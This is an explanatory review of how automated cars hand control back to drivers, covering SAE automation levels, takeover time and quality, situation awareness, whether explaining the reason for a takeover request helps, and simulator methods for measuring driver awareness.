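# Explaining the handover of control from an automated car to its driver

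## How control passes from car to driver

Some cars can drive themselves under limited conditions and need a person to take over when those conditions end. Researchers call this transfer of control from the car to the driver a handover. It matters for safety because the driver may have spent the last half hour doing something other than driving.

Suppose a car is travelling along a motorway at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) while the driver reads on a tablet. The car's camera detects a roadworks sign showing that the lane closes in 300 metres. The software cannot drive through roadworks, so it sounds a chime and lights a symbol on the dashboard ten seconds before the car would reach the barrier. It keeps steering and controlling the speed while the driver looks up, puts the tablet down, and finds the wheel and pedals. Four seconds after the chime she brakes, which switches the automation off.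 By then the car has covered 120 of the 300 metres. She checks her mirror, sees a lorry beside her, brakes harder than she would have liked and pulls in behind it. Her steering is slightly unsteady for a few more seconds, and the handover ends when she is driving normally again.

The chime and the symbol together are the takeover request, the car's signal for the driver to resume control. The ten seconds are the time budget, which runs from the request to the moment the driver must be in control. Safety rules in some markets set a minimum for it. The four seconds are the takeover time, which is how long she takes to resume control after the request. Simulator experiments have measured it many times. In *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, Lu (2020) measures it until the driver steers or brakes. Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly she steers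 and brakes once she has control, and here it was mediocre. A quick takeover can still be poor. Lu cites a 2016 experiment by Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf in which drivers put their hands back on the wheel quickly but still had a poor understanding of the traffic.

### Levels, limits and the stop of last resort

Most of the terms for describing how a person and software divide the work of driving come from an engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the software can drive wherever a person can). The standard's definition of the driving task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination.

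At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, while the driver watches the road, supervises the software and steps in at once when it goes wrong. At Level 3, the software does all of the driving, including watching the road, as long as conditions stay within set limits. The driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request. The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) adds plainer descriptions, which it cautions are not the definitions. In these descriptions, Level 2 needs continual supervision, and Level 3 needs human driving after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction. The example of the reading driver only makes sense at Level 3. Cars sold at that level have worked within narrow limits, and Mercedes-Benz, the first carmaker to win US approval for a Level 3 car, is now backing away from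 the technology, as Perez reports in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*.

The levels describe roles that follow from a car's design, but drivers do not always perform them. A Level 2 driver who is watching a film is still responsible for supervising, and a Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep is still formally responsible for taking over. A car's level therefore gives little information about what the driver is doing when the chime sounds.

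A system's operational design domain is the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and traffic for which engineers designed it. One of SAE International's examples is a system that works only on motorways, in slow traffic, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Roadworks lie outside that domain, so the chime sounds. The limit can be harder to see than a barrier. Another example in the standard is a Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system uses a digital map or follows the vehicle in front, without alerting the driver. A little later the lines fade for longer and the system issues a takeover request, though the two stretches of road might look much the same to the driver.

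The car may request a takeover because it is leaving the domain, because it has come upon a crash scene it cannot steer around, or because a radar sensor has failed. In the standard's example of a radar failure, the Level 3 system slows down and keeps driving for several seconds while the driver gets ready. In all these cases the standard expects the driver to be "receptive", which requires less attention than watching. She should be able to respond to the request as people respond to a fire alarm, without having monitored for it. The standard also assumes that she will notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre pulling the car to one side, even if no chime sounds.

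If the driver does not respond, the vehicle may make a controlled stop in its own lane and switch on the hazard lights. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and distinguishes it from a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that a driver or a more capable system brings about to lower the risk of a crash, for instance on the hard shoulder. Some Level 3 systems can reach the shoulder by themselves when it is clear, but none can guarantee it, whereas Level 4 software must always be able to bring the car to safety without help. A stop in a live lane is better than driving into a barrier, but it leaves a stationary car in the path of traffic, so the driver remains the main safeguard at Level 3.

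### Who starts the transition

Control can also pass between car and driver in other ways. Lu classifies these transitions by who starts them, who is in control afterwards, and whether something required them. The first two criteria give four combinations.

| Who starts it | Who drives afterwards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | She switches off cruise control in light traffic, or grabs the wheel after noticing a fault that set off no warning |
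| Driver | Car | She switches cruise control on, or gives up control because she feels ill |
| Car | Driver | The software reaches its limits and issues a takeover request |
| Car | Car | The car brakes by itself because the driver has not reacted to a vehicle ahead |

The third question splits the two driver-started rows, since a driver may act from preference or from necessity. Software follows rules that its makers built in, so Lu counts every transition it starts as mandatory. The total is six types. (The last row shows that the vocabularies do not quite match: SAE International leaves emergency braking out of its levels because the intervention is momentary.)

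The handover in the third row is the hard one because the car starts the transition but the driver ends up driving. A party that starts the transition and ends up driving is usually prepared. A driver who switches the system off, for example, has usually already seen a reason to, such as cones on the road. When the car starts the transition, she gets the demand first and has to find the reason for it while the time budget runs down.

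She also has to make two changes, taking the controls and turning her attention to the road. Lu separates a transition of control from a transition of monitoring, which is a change in how much the driver watches the road, and represents monitoring by a number, alpha. Alpha ranges from 0, when the driver takes in nothing, as if asleep, to 1, when she is fully aware of what is going on. A Level 2 driver who is doing her job is already at 1 and only has to take the controls. The driver with the tablet starts near 0 and has to reach 1 as well as take the controls. The two changes don't have to happen together. A driver can look up and study the road while the car is still driving, which is the purpose of advance notice, a warning that a takeover request is coming.

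Silent failure, in the first row of the table, is a dangerous case in which the car fails to detect a hazard and issues no takeover request. The driver has to notice the hazard unaided and start the transition herself, which is probably harder than responding to a chime. She also can't benefit from an explanation of the handover, because the car makes no request that it could explain.

### Driver, software and vehicle as a team

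SAE International's standard recognises three "primary actors" in driving, which are the human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle. In this sense, a car at Level 2 or 3 is a human-AI-robot team. The driver is the human, the driving software is the AI, and the machine with its engine, brakes, steering and tyres is the robot. The standard treats the software and the vehicle as separate because they have different roles, even though they may share a processor.

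Separating the software, the vehicle and the driver is useful in a handover because the problem can lie with any of them. When the software cannot handle roadworks, the vehicle itself is sound. A burst tyre is a fault in the vehicle, and the driver feels it through the seat whether or not the software reports it. When the driver has fallen asleep, the problem lies with the driver, and the rest of the car works perfectly. A message that makes sense in one of these cases would be useless or misleading in another.

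*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes increasingly autonomous machines as moving from tools to teammates. It lists four commitments that such teamwork requires, drawn from earlier work by Klein and colleagues: the members agree to work together, can predict one another's actions, accept direction from one another, and maintain common ground. A Level 3 car meets some of these by design. The driver agrees to stay receptive when she switches the system on, and under the standard, the system should give up control whenever she asks for it. The handover is weakest on common ground, because the software has a record of the last few minutes of traffic that the driver lacks, and a chime gives her none of that information.

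The car and driver are a team only in a limited sense. The software has no stake in the outcome, and the two communicate mostly through a few signals whose meaning a manufacturer fixed years before.

### Situation awareness and mental models

When the driver looks up, she lacks situation awareness. The usual account, which the engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995, divides it into three levels. The first is perceiving what is around the car, such as orange cones ahead and a lorry in the mirror. The second is understanding what these things mean. In this case, the driver's lane is about to end, and the lorry fills the space she would move into. The third is projecting what will happen next. If both vehicles hold their speed, the lorry will still be alongside when the lane runs out, so she has to brake and go in behind it. A driver can reach only the first level, where she sees the cones but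 does not know what to do about them.

Situation awareness is a driver's understanding of the road at this moment, while a mental model is a more lasting idea of what the car can do, is doing and will do. A driver whose car once followed the traffic through roadworks may believe that it can handle them. She will see the cones, understand them correctly, and still wait for the car to deal with them, because her mental model is wrong. A message about a lane closure can correct a driver's situation awareness within seconds, but her mental model is more likely to change over many trips or with training. Researchers say that a team has a shared mental model when its members have compatible ideas of the task and of each other's part in it.

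### Explanation, alarm, display and explainability

In a handover, an explanation tells the driver why the car is returning control, what the hazard is or what the car will do next. "Lane closed ahead" identifies a hazard, and "Slowing to 80" describes the car's next action. "Radar fault" gives a reason for the request that does not involve a hazard on the road. This may help because the driver can stop looking for an obstacle that does not exist.

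*Automated Failure-Mode Clustering and Labeling for Informed Car-To-Driver Handover in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2020) states that cars at the time handed over control with a generic alert, which conveys only that the driver must act. The paper also discusses an earlier experiment with "pre-alerts", a series of beeps starting several seconds before the transfer. Drivers who heard them left their other task sooner and looked more at the road but, as the paper points out, still had to work out the reason for the handover themselves.

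Tabrez and colleagues proposed a simulator study to test how much the missing content helps drivers, but published only the design, without results. Some drivers would hear a general phrase such as "Handing over control!". Others would hear the object causing the problem, its direction, or both, and a further group would hear both in a complete sentence. Tabrez and colleagues expected the short phrase with both facts to work best, because a full sentence takes longer to say and the extra words don't help enough to justify the delay. A longer explanation is not automatically better, because drivers have to listen to it and drive in the same few seconds.

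Many cars also have a screen that shows the lanes and vehicles their sensors have detected. The closed lane may well appear on this display among a dozen other objects, relevant or not, and the driver has to work out which one prompted the request to take over. An explanation identifies the cause for her, but it can identify the wrong one.

Warnings and explanations of hazards leave the action to the driver. Kong and colleagues class them as soft protection. In hard protection, the machine itself prevents a dangerous action. Soft protection fails when a person with little awareness of the situation overrides it, while hard protection can startle someone who does not know the system.

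Explainability, by contrast, is a property of the software: the degree to which people can recover the reasons for its decisions and put them in terms they understand. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) uses "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms. Kong and colleagues distinguish between model explainability, explanations and explainable interfaces. In their usage, model explainability concerns AI researchers, who judge it by criteria such as accuracy and completeness. An explanation is what a user receives as speech, text or pictures, and an "explainable interface" fits that material to a particular task.

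Explainability and explanation can each exist without the other. A car can announce "roadworks ahead" because a map lists roadworks at that spot, even if nobody understands its neural network. Engineers might trace every reason for a car's decision in the laboratory, while the driver on the road hears only a chime. Evidence that researchers neglect explainability therefore does not by itself show that drivers lack explanations, or that the explanations they get fail to help.

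### Reinforcement learning

Atakishiyev and colleagues divide the work of driving software into perception (detecting the road and the objects on it), localization (establishing where the car is), planning and control. When engineers build these stages separately, they can often tell which one had a problem. Tracing a reason is harder when the behaviour comes from training, and reinforcement learning is one way of training it. The software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward after each one. Training adjusts its policy, the learned rule that maps what the car observes to what it does, to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for slightly less. In the closing-lane example, suppose the reward is 1 for every second of smooth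 progress and −100 for a collision, ignoring γ. Staying in the lane until the last moment earns 5 points but carries, say, a 10 per cent chance of a crash, so it is worth 5 − 10 = −5 on average. Merging early earns only 3 points, with a 1 per cent chance of a crash, and is worth 3 − 1 = 2. After enough trials the policy merges early because training has shifted thousands or millions of numerical weights, none of which is labelled "lane closed ahead". The reward in this example also has no term for what the driver understands, so nothing in the training pushes the software to give a reason the driver could use.

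## Why an explanation might help: the argument from situation awareness

Even if a car can give its driver a reason for the handover, the reason may not make the handover safer. Tabrez and colleagues expect that it will, because a driver who knows more about the situation should turn sooner to the parts of the road that matter. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A driver who does not have to watch the road loses situation awareness.
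2. After a bare alarm, the driver knows that something is wrong but still has to find out what.
3. Naming the hazard shortens that search.
4. A shorter search leaves more time to act, and the driver uses the time to act more safely.

The second half of step 4 is easy to leave out, but without it an explanation could make drivers faster and no safer.

### Losing awareness and finding the hazard

*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) uses a scheme by Merat and colleagues to describe how drivers lose awareness. A driver is in the control loop when she steers and watches the road, on the loop when she only watches, and out of the loop when she stops watching. The driver with the tablet is out of the loop. The paper also cites a 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris to support the point that people who only observe an automated system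 may still perceive what is there but no longer understand what it means. If so, a Level 2 driver who has watched the road could also benefit from an explanation.

Drivers take longer to rebuild awareness of the traffic than to grab the wheel. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway, each lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked which were faster or slower than their own. Errors in the number and position of the cars stopped falling once clips were about 7 to 12 seconds long, but judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. These times are only a rough guide to a real handover. A driver looking up from a tablet may need longer, since the participants were watching from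 the first frame, but may also need less time, since a driver does not have to reproduce every car.

The claim about lost awareness would not hold for a driver who kept up with the traffic while doing something else, and some designs aim to make this possible. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) explores vibrations that keep the driver informed of road conditions during automated driving, well before any takeover request. It uses touch alone, which should make drivers less likely to confuse these cues with takeover requests, since those usually combine several kinds of signal. If such cues work, an explanation at handover has less awareness to restore.

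A driver who hears a bare alarm has to search for the hazard, and some hazards take longer to find than others. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulator study in which drivers had 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds' notice of a latent hazard, one that has not yet appeared, such as a pedestrian who might step out. They needed at least 8 seconds to detect it as accurately as people who had been driving all along. Naming the hazard could save drivers a lot of time, provided the car has detected it.

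A car standing still in the driver's own lane is much easier to find. In *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) put such a car into some of their clips and asked 32 participants whether they would steer left, steer right, brake or do nothing. Traffic in the next lanes could block one side or both. After clips of 3 to 9 seconds, about 95 per cent of the answers were right when there was no hazard, against 75 to 80 per cent when there was one. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to participants having trouble working out which way to go, although they could easily see that they had to act. In a case like this, step 2 of the argument is close to false. The message "Car stopped ahead" would not help, because the driver would already have seen the car. "Left lane clear" would help with the harder question,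 but the car would then be giving advice about the traffic, and a mistake could send the driver into the side of another vehicle.

There is less evidence on whether naming a hazard shortens the search for it. It would not if the driver needed longer to take in the message than to find the hazard unaided, or if the message named the wrong thing. Lu and colleagues mention an experiment in which Yang and colleagues used a strip of lights to inform drivers about the state of the automation and potential hazards. Drivers with the strip were less likely to slam on the brakes as their first response. They were also more likely to look at the road while the automation was still on, so the strip may have worked by keeping them aware rather than by shortening a search.

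### From a shorter search to a safer takeover

Even if an explanation saves the driver two seconds, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that her driving will improve much. In a simulator, 57 drivers each took over nine times, in three densities of traffic and while doing a memory task at three levels of difficulty. Each takeover request came 7 seconds before the car would have hit a crash scene. Liang and colleagues measured each driver's situation awareness and "spare capacity" (what she is able to do minus what the task demands of her), and compared how well each helped to predict the takeover. Drivers with better awareness responded faster, especially in their reflexive reactions, but spare capacity mattered more for the quality of the takeover.

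This result complicates step 4, because a driver may know exactly what the hazard is and still steer badly when the manoeuvre takes all her capacity. An explanation could make the task easier by saving her from having to work out the cause, but listening to it could also use up capacity. The result does not show which effect is larger, because it is a statistical association across drivers and situations, and much of the awareness and capacity data comes from the drivers' own ratings.

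The link between awareness and good decisions is also weaker than the argument suggests. In their 2020 clip experiment, Lu and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately participants placed the surrounding cars and how often they chose the right response, although they did find one for relative speed. When the left lane was blocked and participants correctly chose to steer right, they afterwards failed to place a car in the left lane 31 per cent of the time. Some may have guessed correctly, and others may have seen the car but forgotten it by the time they rebuilt the scene, as critics who say such tests measure memory would argue. Still, drivers apparently can respond correctly without being able to report everything in the traffic around them.

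*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that takeover times usually have a long upper tail, so a fair number of drivers need much longer than average. Saving two seconds could be decisive for them but make no difference to a driver with time to spare. The review also describes an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, then get worse when the budget is unnecessarily long. An explanation that speeds up an already comfortable handover would therefore gain little.

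### Matching the message to the three levels

The argument is that drivers need information, but it doesn't specify which information. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) assigns a kind of explanation to each of Endsley's three levels. For perception, people need to know what the system did or is doing; for comprehension, why; and for projection, what it will do next or would do if something changed. Avetisyan and colleagues adapted this scheme to driving. Their messages for a scene in which a pedestrian runs into the road appear below, beside invented ones for the closing lane.

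| Level of awareness | Question | Pedestrian message, from Avetisyan and colleagues | Closing-lane message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What? | "Running pedestrian detected" | "Lane closed ahead" |
| Comprehension | Why? | "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street" | "The system cannot drive through roadworks" |
| Projection | What next, or what if? | "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" | "The car will stop in this lane unless you take over" |

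Sanneman and Shah's version covers only awareness of the AI system's behaviour, which they treat as one part of awareness of the whole situation, while the pedestrian messages are mostly about the road. A driver taking over needs to be aware of both the system's behaviour and the road, because the lorry in her mirror may matter to her even if it played no part in the software's decision to hand over.

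Sanneman and Shah recommend using Endsley's goal-directed task analysis to choose what an explanation should contain. The designer lists a person's goals, then the decisions that each goal requires, then the information that each decision requires at all three levels. For the driver in the closing lane, the goal is to get past the roadworks and the decision is whether to change lanes now or brake first. To decide, she needs to know about the closing lane and the lorry, but hardly anything about the inner workings of the software. An engineer studying the same handover the next day would mostly want to know how the software worked.

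Projection, the third level, is the hardest to deal with. Participants took longest to judge relative speeds in the 2017 clips, and a driver needs those to project where the lorry will be, so a message at this level might save her the most work. Sanneman and Shah similarly say that a skilled engineer operating a planetary rover could sometimes work out the projection from the lower levels, but often not in the time available. Avetisyan and colleagues suspect that the projection was easy in their pedestrian scene, where anyone who knew that the pedestrian meant to cross could see the risk without hearing a percentage. Whether the third level is worth including probably depends on how hard the projection is to make.

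### Shared mental models

A second argument, from research on human-robot teams, is that teammates with a shared mental model can predict one another. This argument concerns many handovers rather than one. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists what a person should know about an AI system to work with it and oversee it, including its status, its present and projected performance, and the information it has. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) likewise links situation awareness to how well a team's mental models align. Tabrez and colleagues apply the idea to cars. A driver who hears "lane closed ahead" at several handovers learns that the car does not handle closed lanes, and next time she may prepare to take over as soon as she sees the cones.

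She might learn this from experience without any message, but she might also draw the wrong lesson from it. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) tested a car with a dashboard display of the concepts behind its driving decisions on a private track. The car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up area, and the safety driver assumed the area was the cause. According to the display, the car was stopping because it was close to other vehicles. The driver moved it away from the parked cars and switched the automation back on, and the car drove on. When Kenny and colleagues replayed this and two other incidents to people online, the explanations improved the mental models of 8 out of 9 experts and 27 out of 30 non-experts.

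These people were watching the car or a video of it, and none of them had to take over unprepared within a few seconds, so the result is limited evidence about handovers. The shared-model argument also does not show that the explanation has to come during the handover. Avetisyan and colleagues cite an experiment by Körber, Prasch and Bengler in which drivers heard the cause of a takeover request only after they had taken over, and still understood the system better. If drivers learn just as much from a later explanation, the car could sound a plain alarm and give the reason two minutes later, when the driver has nothing urgent to do. Only the argument about shortening the search supports spending part of the time budget on an explanation.

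A shared model should also give the car information about the driver. Kong and colleagues want interfaces through which the machine learns about the person, including what she is aware of. Most of the argument about handovers leaves this out. If the car cannot detect whether the driver has seen the lorry, it has no basis for selecting whether to include the lorry in its explanation.

### Three predictions and the cost of words

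Tabrez and colleagues used the argument to make three predictions for their proposed simulator study. They planned to measure how often drivers avoided a crash and how helpful drivers found the alert.

The broadest prediction is that a description of the failure will generally help drivers more than a generic alarm. This tests the whole chain at once, so a null result would not show which step had failed. It could also mean that the scenario was so easy that nearly everyone avoided the crash in every condition.

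On this argument, naming both the object and its direction should also work better than naming either alone. A driver who hears only "pedestrian" has to scan the whole scene, and one who hears only "left" may look there without recognising the hazard. If the hazard is straight ahead in the driver's own lane, the direction adds little.

Finally, they predict that the short phrase will work better than the full sentence. They cite research by the psychologist Mary Potter as evidence that people can extract meaning from incomplete sentences and hold it in mind briefly.

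If the car's voice speaks at 2.5 words a second, it can say 25 words in a time budget of 10 seconds. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 361 metres in that time.

| Message | Words | Time to speak | Distance covered | Left of the 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lane closed ahead" | 3 | 1.2 s | 43 m | 8.8 s |
| "The lane ahead is closed for roadworks, so please take over now" | 12 | 4.8 s | 173 m | 5.2 s |
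| "Your lane closes for roadworks three hundred and sixty metres ahead, a lorry is beside you on the left, and if neither of you changes speed it will still be there when the lane ends" | 35 | 14 s | 506 m | None |

The longest message covers all the driver's needs, but the car would reach the barrier 4 seconds before the message ended. The three pedestrian messages from Avetisyan and colleagues total 18 words, and a voice would take 7.2 seconds to read them one after another.

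The table overstates the time a driver loses to an explanation, because she can move while she listens. Lu and colleagues (2017) summarise a simulator study by Gold and colleagues in which drivers looked away from their other task after 0.5 seconds on average, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about 3 seconds. The three-word phrase would end before her hands reached the wheel, but the twelve-word sentence would still be playing when she checked the mirror, and by then she might well have seen the cones.

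Let *B* be the time budget, *S* the time the driver spends searching, and *L* the part of the listening time during which she cannot search. The time left to act is then *B* − *S* − *L*, and an explanation gains time only if it cuts *S* by more than *L*. Suppose a driver with a bare alarm searches for 4 of her 10 seconds, which leaves her 6. If either of the two shorter messages would halve the search but she has to hear it out first, the phrase leaves 10 − 2 − 1.2 = 6.8 seconds, a gain of 0.8, and the sentence leaves 10 − 2 − 4.8 = 3.2 seconds, a loss of 2.8. If she can listen and search at the same time, *L* is close to zero and both messages gain her about 2 seconds. Word order still matters in that case, because she hears "closed" after 0.8 seconds in the phrase and after 2 seconds in the sentence. These search times are invented, and only an experiment can supply real ones.

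### Objections to explaining

The sums leave out the driver's attention. Sanneman and Shah warn that a person whose mental capacity is already taken up may miss some or all of an explanation. Speech can reduce the problem, since the driver's eyes are busy and her ears may be free, though it does not help much if she was on the phone. An explanation can also lower her workload by sparing her some reasoning. Sanneman and Shah cite several military studies in which more information about an automated system improved performance without a significant effect on workload, but they call for more research before anyone generalises from them. They also distinguish between the workload from a single message and the workload from all the messages on a trip. A phrase that is harmless once could become a distraction if the car hands over at every set of faded lane lines.

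Naming a hazard may also hold the driver's gaze on it when she should be looking elsewhere. At the end of the 1-second clips in the 2020 experiment, 48 per cent of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror if there was no hazard, but only 10 per cent if there was a stationary car in their lane. Lu and colleagues compare this to the "weapon focus" of crime witnesses, who stare at the gun and cannot describe the rest of the scene. A voice saying "stopped car ahead" might strengthen this effect. In the longer clips, though, the hazard made no significant difference to how well participants rebuilt the scene, which suggests that people look around once they have a few seconds. The danger is probably greatest when the request comes very late, but then there is hardly time for a message.

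The message may also describe something that isn't there. Kenny and colleagues tested a car that repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone while its display indicated that it was approaching a stopped vehicle, though there was none. The display correctly gave the reason for the software's decision, which could have taught an engineer something. But a driver who heard "stopped vehicle ahead" in a handover would have spent part of her time budget looking for it. The argument from situation awareness holds only if the explanation is correct about the road, which an accurate report of the software's reasons doesn't guarantee.

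Explanations may make drivers trust the car more without making them any readier to take over. Avetisyan and colleagues, for example, measured trust, workload and satisfaction among online participants, none of whom had to take control. A driver reassured by the messages might look up less often, expecting the car to warn of every danger in time. Sanneman and Shah reply that explanations should match trust to what the system can do, which sometimes means lowering it. Trust fell in this way in one of the track tests by Kenny and colleagues. The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the display put the probability of a nearby cyclist below 1 per cent. The driver noticed and began to switch on the automation at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the planning software received no data about cyclists and that a separate emergency system had done the braking. The driver's caution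 was justified, but the safe stops alone would have given no reason for it.

When the hazard is obvious, an explanation may be unnecessary. Kenny and colleagues tested 100 people online with recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, giving half the conditions real explanations and the others placeholder text about the car's motion. When the car's behaviour was surprising, the explanations improved awareness at all three levels, by 1.29 standard deviations for perception, 1.00 for comprehension and 0.61 for projection. When the behaviour was unsurprising, they found no significant effect in either direction. A carmaker could therefore save its explanations for surprising handovers, but the software would have to predict what will surprise a driver who has been reading for half an hour. Using a three-word phrase every time avoids that prediction and wastes at most 1.2 seconds when the driver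 doesn't need it.

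## Simulator experiments on how drivers regain control

Most of the evidence on how drivers regain control comes from driving simulators, where the car usually requests a takeover with a beep, a symbol or a sentence that gives no reason. An explanation is worth adding only if it improves on these plain requests, for example by saving the driver time.

### A typical experiment

Liang and colleagues' experiment on awareness and spare capacity, run at Delft University of Technology, has a design common in this field. Participants sat behind a steering wheel and pedals, facing three large screens, and wore eye-tracking glasses. The simulated car drove itself along a two-lane motorway while they did a memory task, pressing a button whenever a blue box returned to an earlier position. Between 30 and 60 seconds into the session, the car beeped three times and showed a text alert. Participants then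 had to take over and change lanes to avoid a crash scene ahead. Afterwards they gave control back to the car and rated the experience in a questionnaire.

Other researchers vary the distraction, the hazard or the request. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, had drivers hold a conversation, do a memory task or do nothing. A recorded voice then asked them, without saying why, to take control until the car could resume. Meteier, Capallera and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Obstacle Type and Cognitive Task on Situation Awareness*, had half their drivers count backwards aloud.

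In the simulator, Liang and colleagues timed how long drivers took to look at the road, press the button that switches off the automation, and make their first deliberate driving action. They call the time to that last step the takeover time. They judged the quality of each takeover by the driver's hardest steering, braking and acceleration, and by the minimum time to collision, which is how close the car came to an impact, measured in seconds. They also asked drivers how risky the takeover felt and how satisfied they were with it.

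### How long drivers take

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave distracted drivers either 5 or 7 seconds to take over control. Drivers given 5 seconds decided and reacted faster, but generally worse. A comparison group that had been driving manually all along did better. Gold and Bengler later reported that drivers given 5 seconds looked at the road after an average of 0.7 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.5. Drivers given 7 seconds took 0.9 and 1.8 seconds.

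Drivers apparently adjust their pace to the time they think they have, so average times from experiments on urgent handovers don't apply to handovers without a hazard. A Level 3 car would make many handovers of this second kind, for instance when it leaves the motorway at a planned exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, reviewed the field and found little research on them, so they ran an experiment. According to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, their 26 participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control at a simulated 70 mph. A car at that speed covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 in the longer. Drivers with a second task were slower and varied more.

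The researchers advise designers to consider the whole range of times, not only the average, in the University of Southampton's announcement of the result, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Allowing only the median time would give half of all drivers too little time. But the experiment involved no imminent danger, and the person who took 25.7 seconds may have been in no hurry. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a review in which drivers without time pressure took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure, depending on what else they were doing.

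The largest comparison is a meta-analysis of 129 studies, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues. Lu summarises it as finding that the urgency of the situation and the kind of signal both influenced how quickly drivers took over. Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers were slower when they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and faster when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. Most simulator participants take over several times in an hour, so their times may be shorter than those of drivers on the road.

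A handover also continues long after the driver's first action. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues switched the automation off either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for some time. Drivers steered more steadily when the switch was predictable, but in both conditions they took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car in its lane. Liang and colleagues stopped measuring at the first lane change, so their results leave out much of this period.

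### Hands before understanding

A driver can put her hands on the wheel at the sound of a beep, because the movement is practised and requires no knowledge of the traffic. Understanding the traffic takes longer because she has to look at the road and then the mirrors, one glance at a time. She may need to check a mirror twice, since she can hardly tell from a single glance whether a lorry is gaining on her. Lu mentions experiments with takeover times as short as one second and considers this too short for gaining situation awareness.

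Drivers in Gold and Bengler's 7-second group touched the wheel much sooner than people in the 2017 clip experiment could count the surrounding cars, which took 7 to 12 seconds. The two tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that many drivers steer or brake with only a partial picture of the road.

A fast takeover can be a poor one. If one driver brakes hard after 2 seconds without checking her mirror, and another looks first and changes lanes smoothly after 4 seconds, the first has the shorter takeover time but may have caused a crash behind her. Meteier and colleagues warn against using response time alone, because a short one may mean that the driver reacted hastily. Liang and colleagues add that researchers often confuse reflexes, such as grabbing the wheel, with deliberate control of the car, which may be why the findings on awareness and takeover time conflict.

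A longer takeover time therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation has failed. If a message delays the driver's first action by half a second but she uses that time to check the mirror, she is probably better off. In an experiment that reports only takeover times, the delay would count against the explanation.

### Measuring situation awareness

Researchers cannot observe awareness directly, and each way of estimating it has problems. The easiest is to ask. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that drivers usually fill in afterwards. They rate their understanding of the situation (*U*), how much attention it demanded (*D*) and how much attention they had to give (*S*), and the score is

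*U* − (*D* − *S*).

A driver who gives ratings of 5, 6 and 4 scores 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. If the traffic gets heavier and she raises her demand rating to 7, her score falls to 2, even if she understands the traffic as well as before. In *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time*, Zhou, Yang and de Winter (2021) point out a more basic weakness, which is that people can't report what they are unaware of. A driver who never noticed a lorry has no reason to give herself a low rating.

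The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests the driver's knowledge instead. The experimenter freezes the simulation, often blanks the screen, and asks the driver what was around her, what it meant and what was about to happen. Because the answers are right or wrong, she can't overrate her own awareness. But freezing the simulation during a takeover interrupts the process the experimenter wants to study, and the questions may prompt the driver to pay attention again. Zhou and colleagues mention a team that decided against the method for this reason. Experiments with video clips avoid the interruption by asking the questions at the end of the clip, but their participants don't have to drive.

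Eye tracking can run continuously without interrupting the experiment, but a driver can look at a lorry without working out what it means for her. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which the time drivers spent looking at the road predicted their readiness to take over with only about 60 per cent accuracy. However, when de Winter and colleagues had people monitor six dials, where they looked was more closely related to their performance than their answers in a freeze test were.

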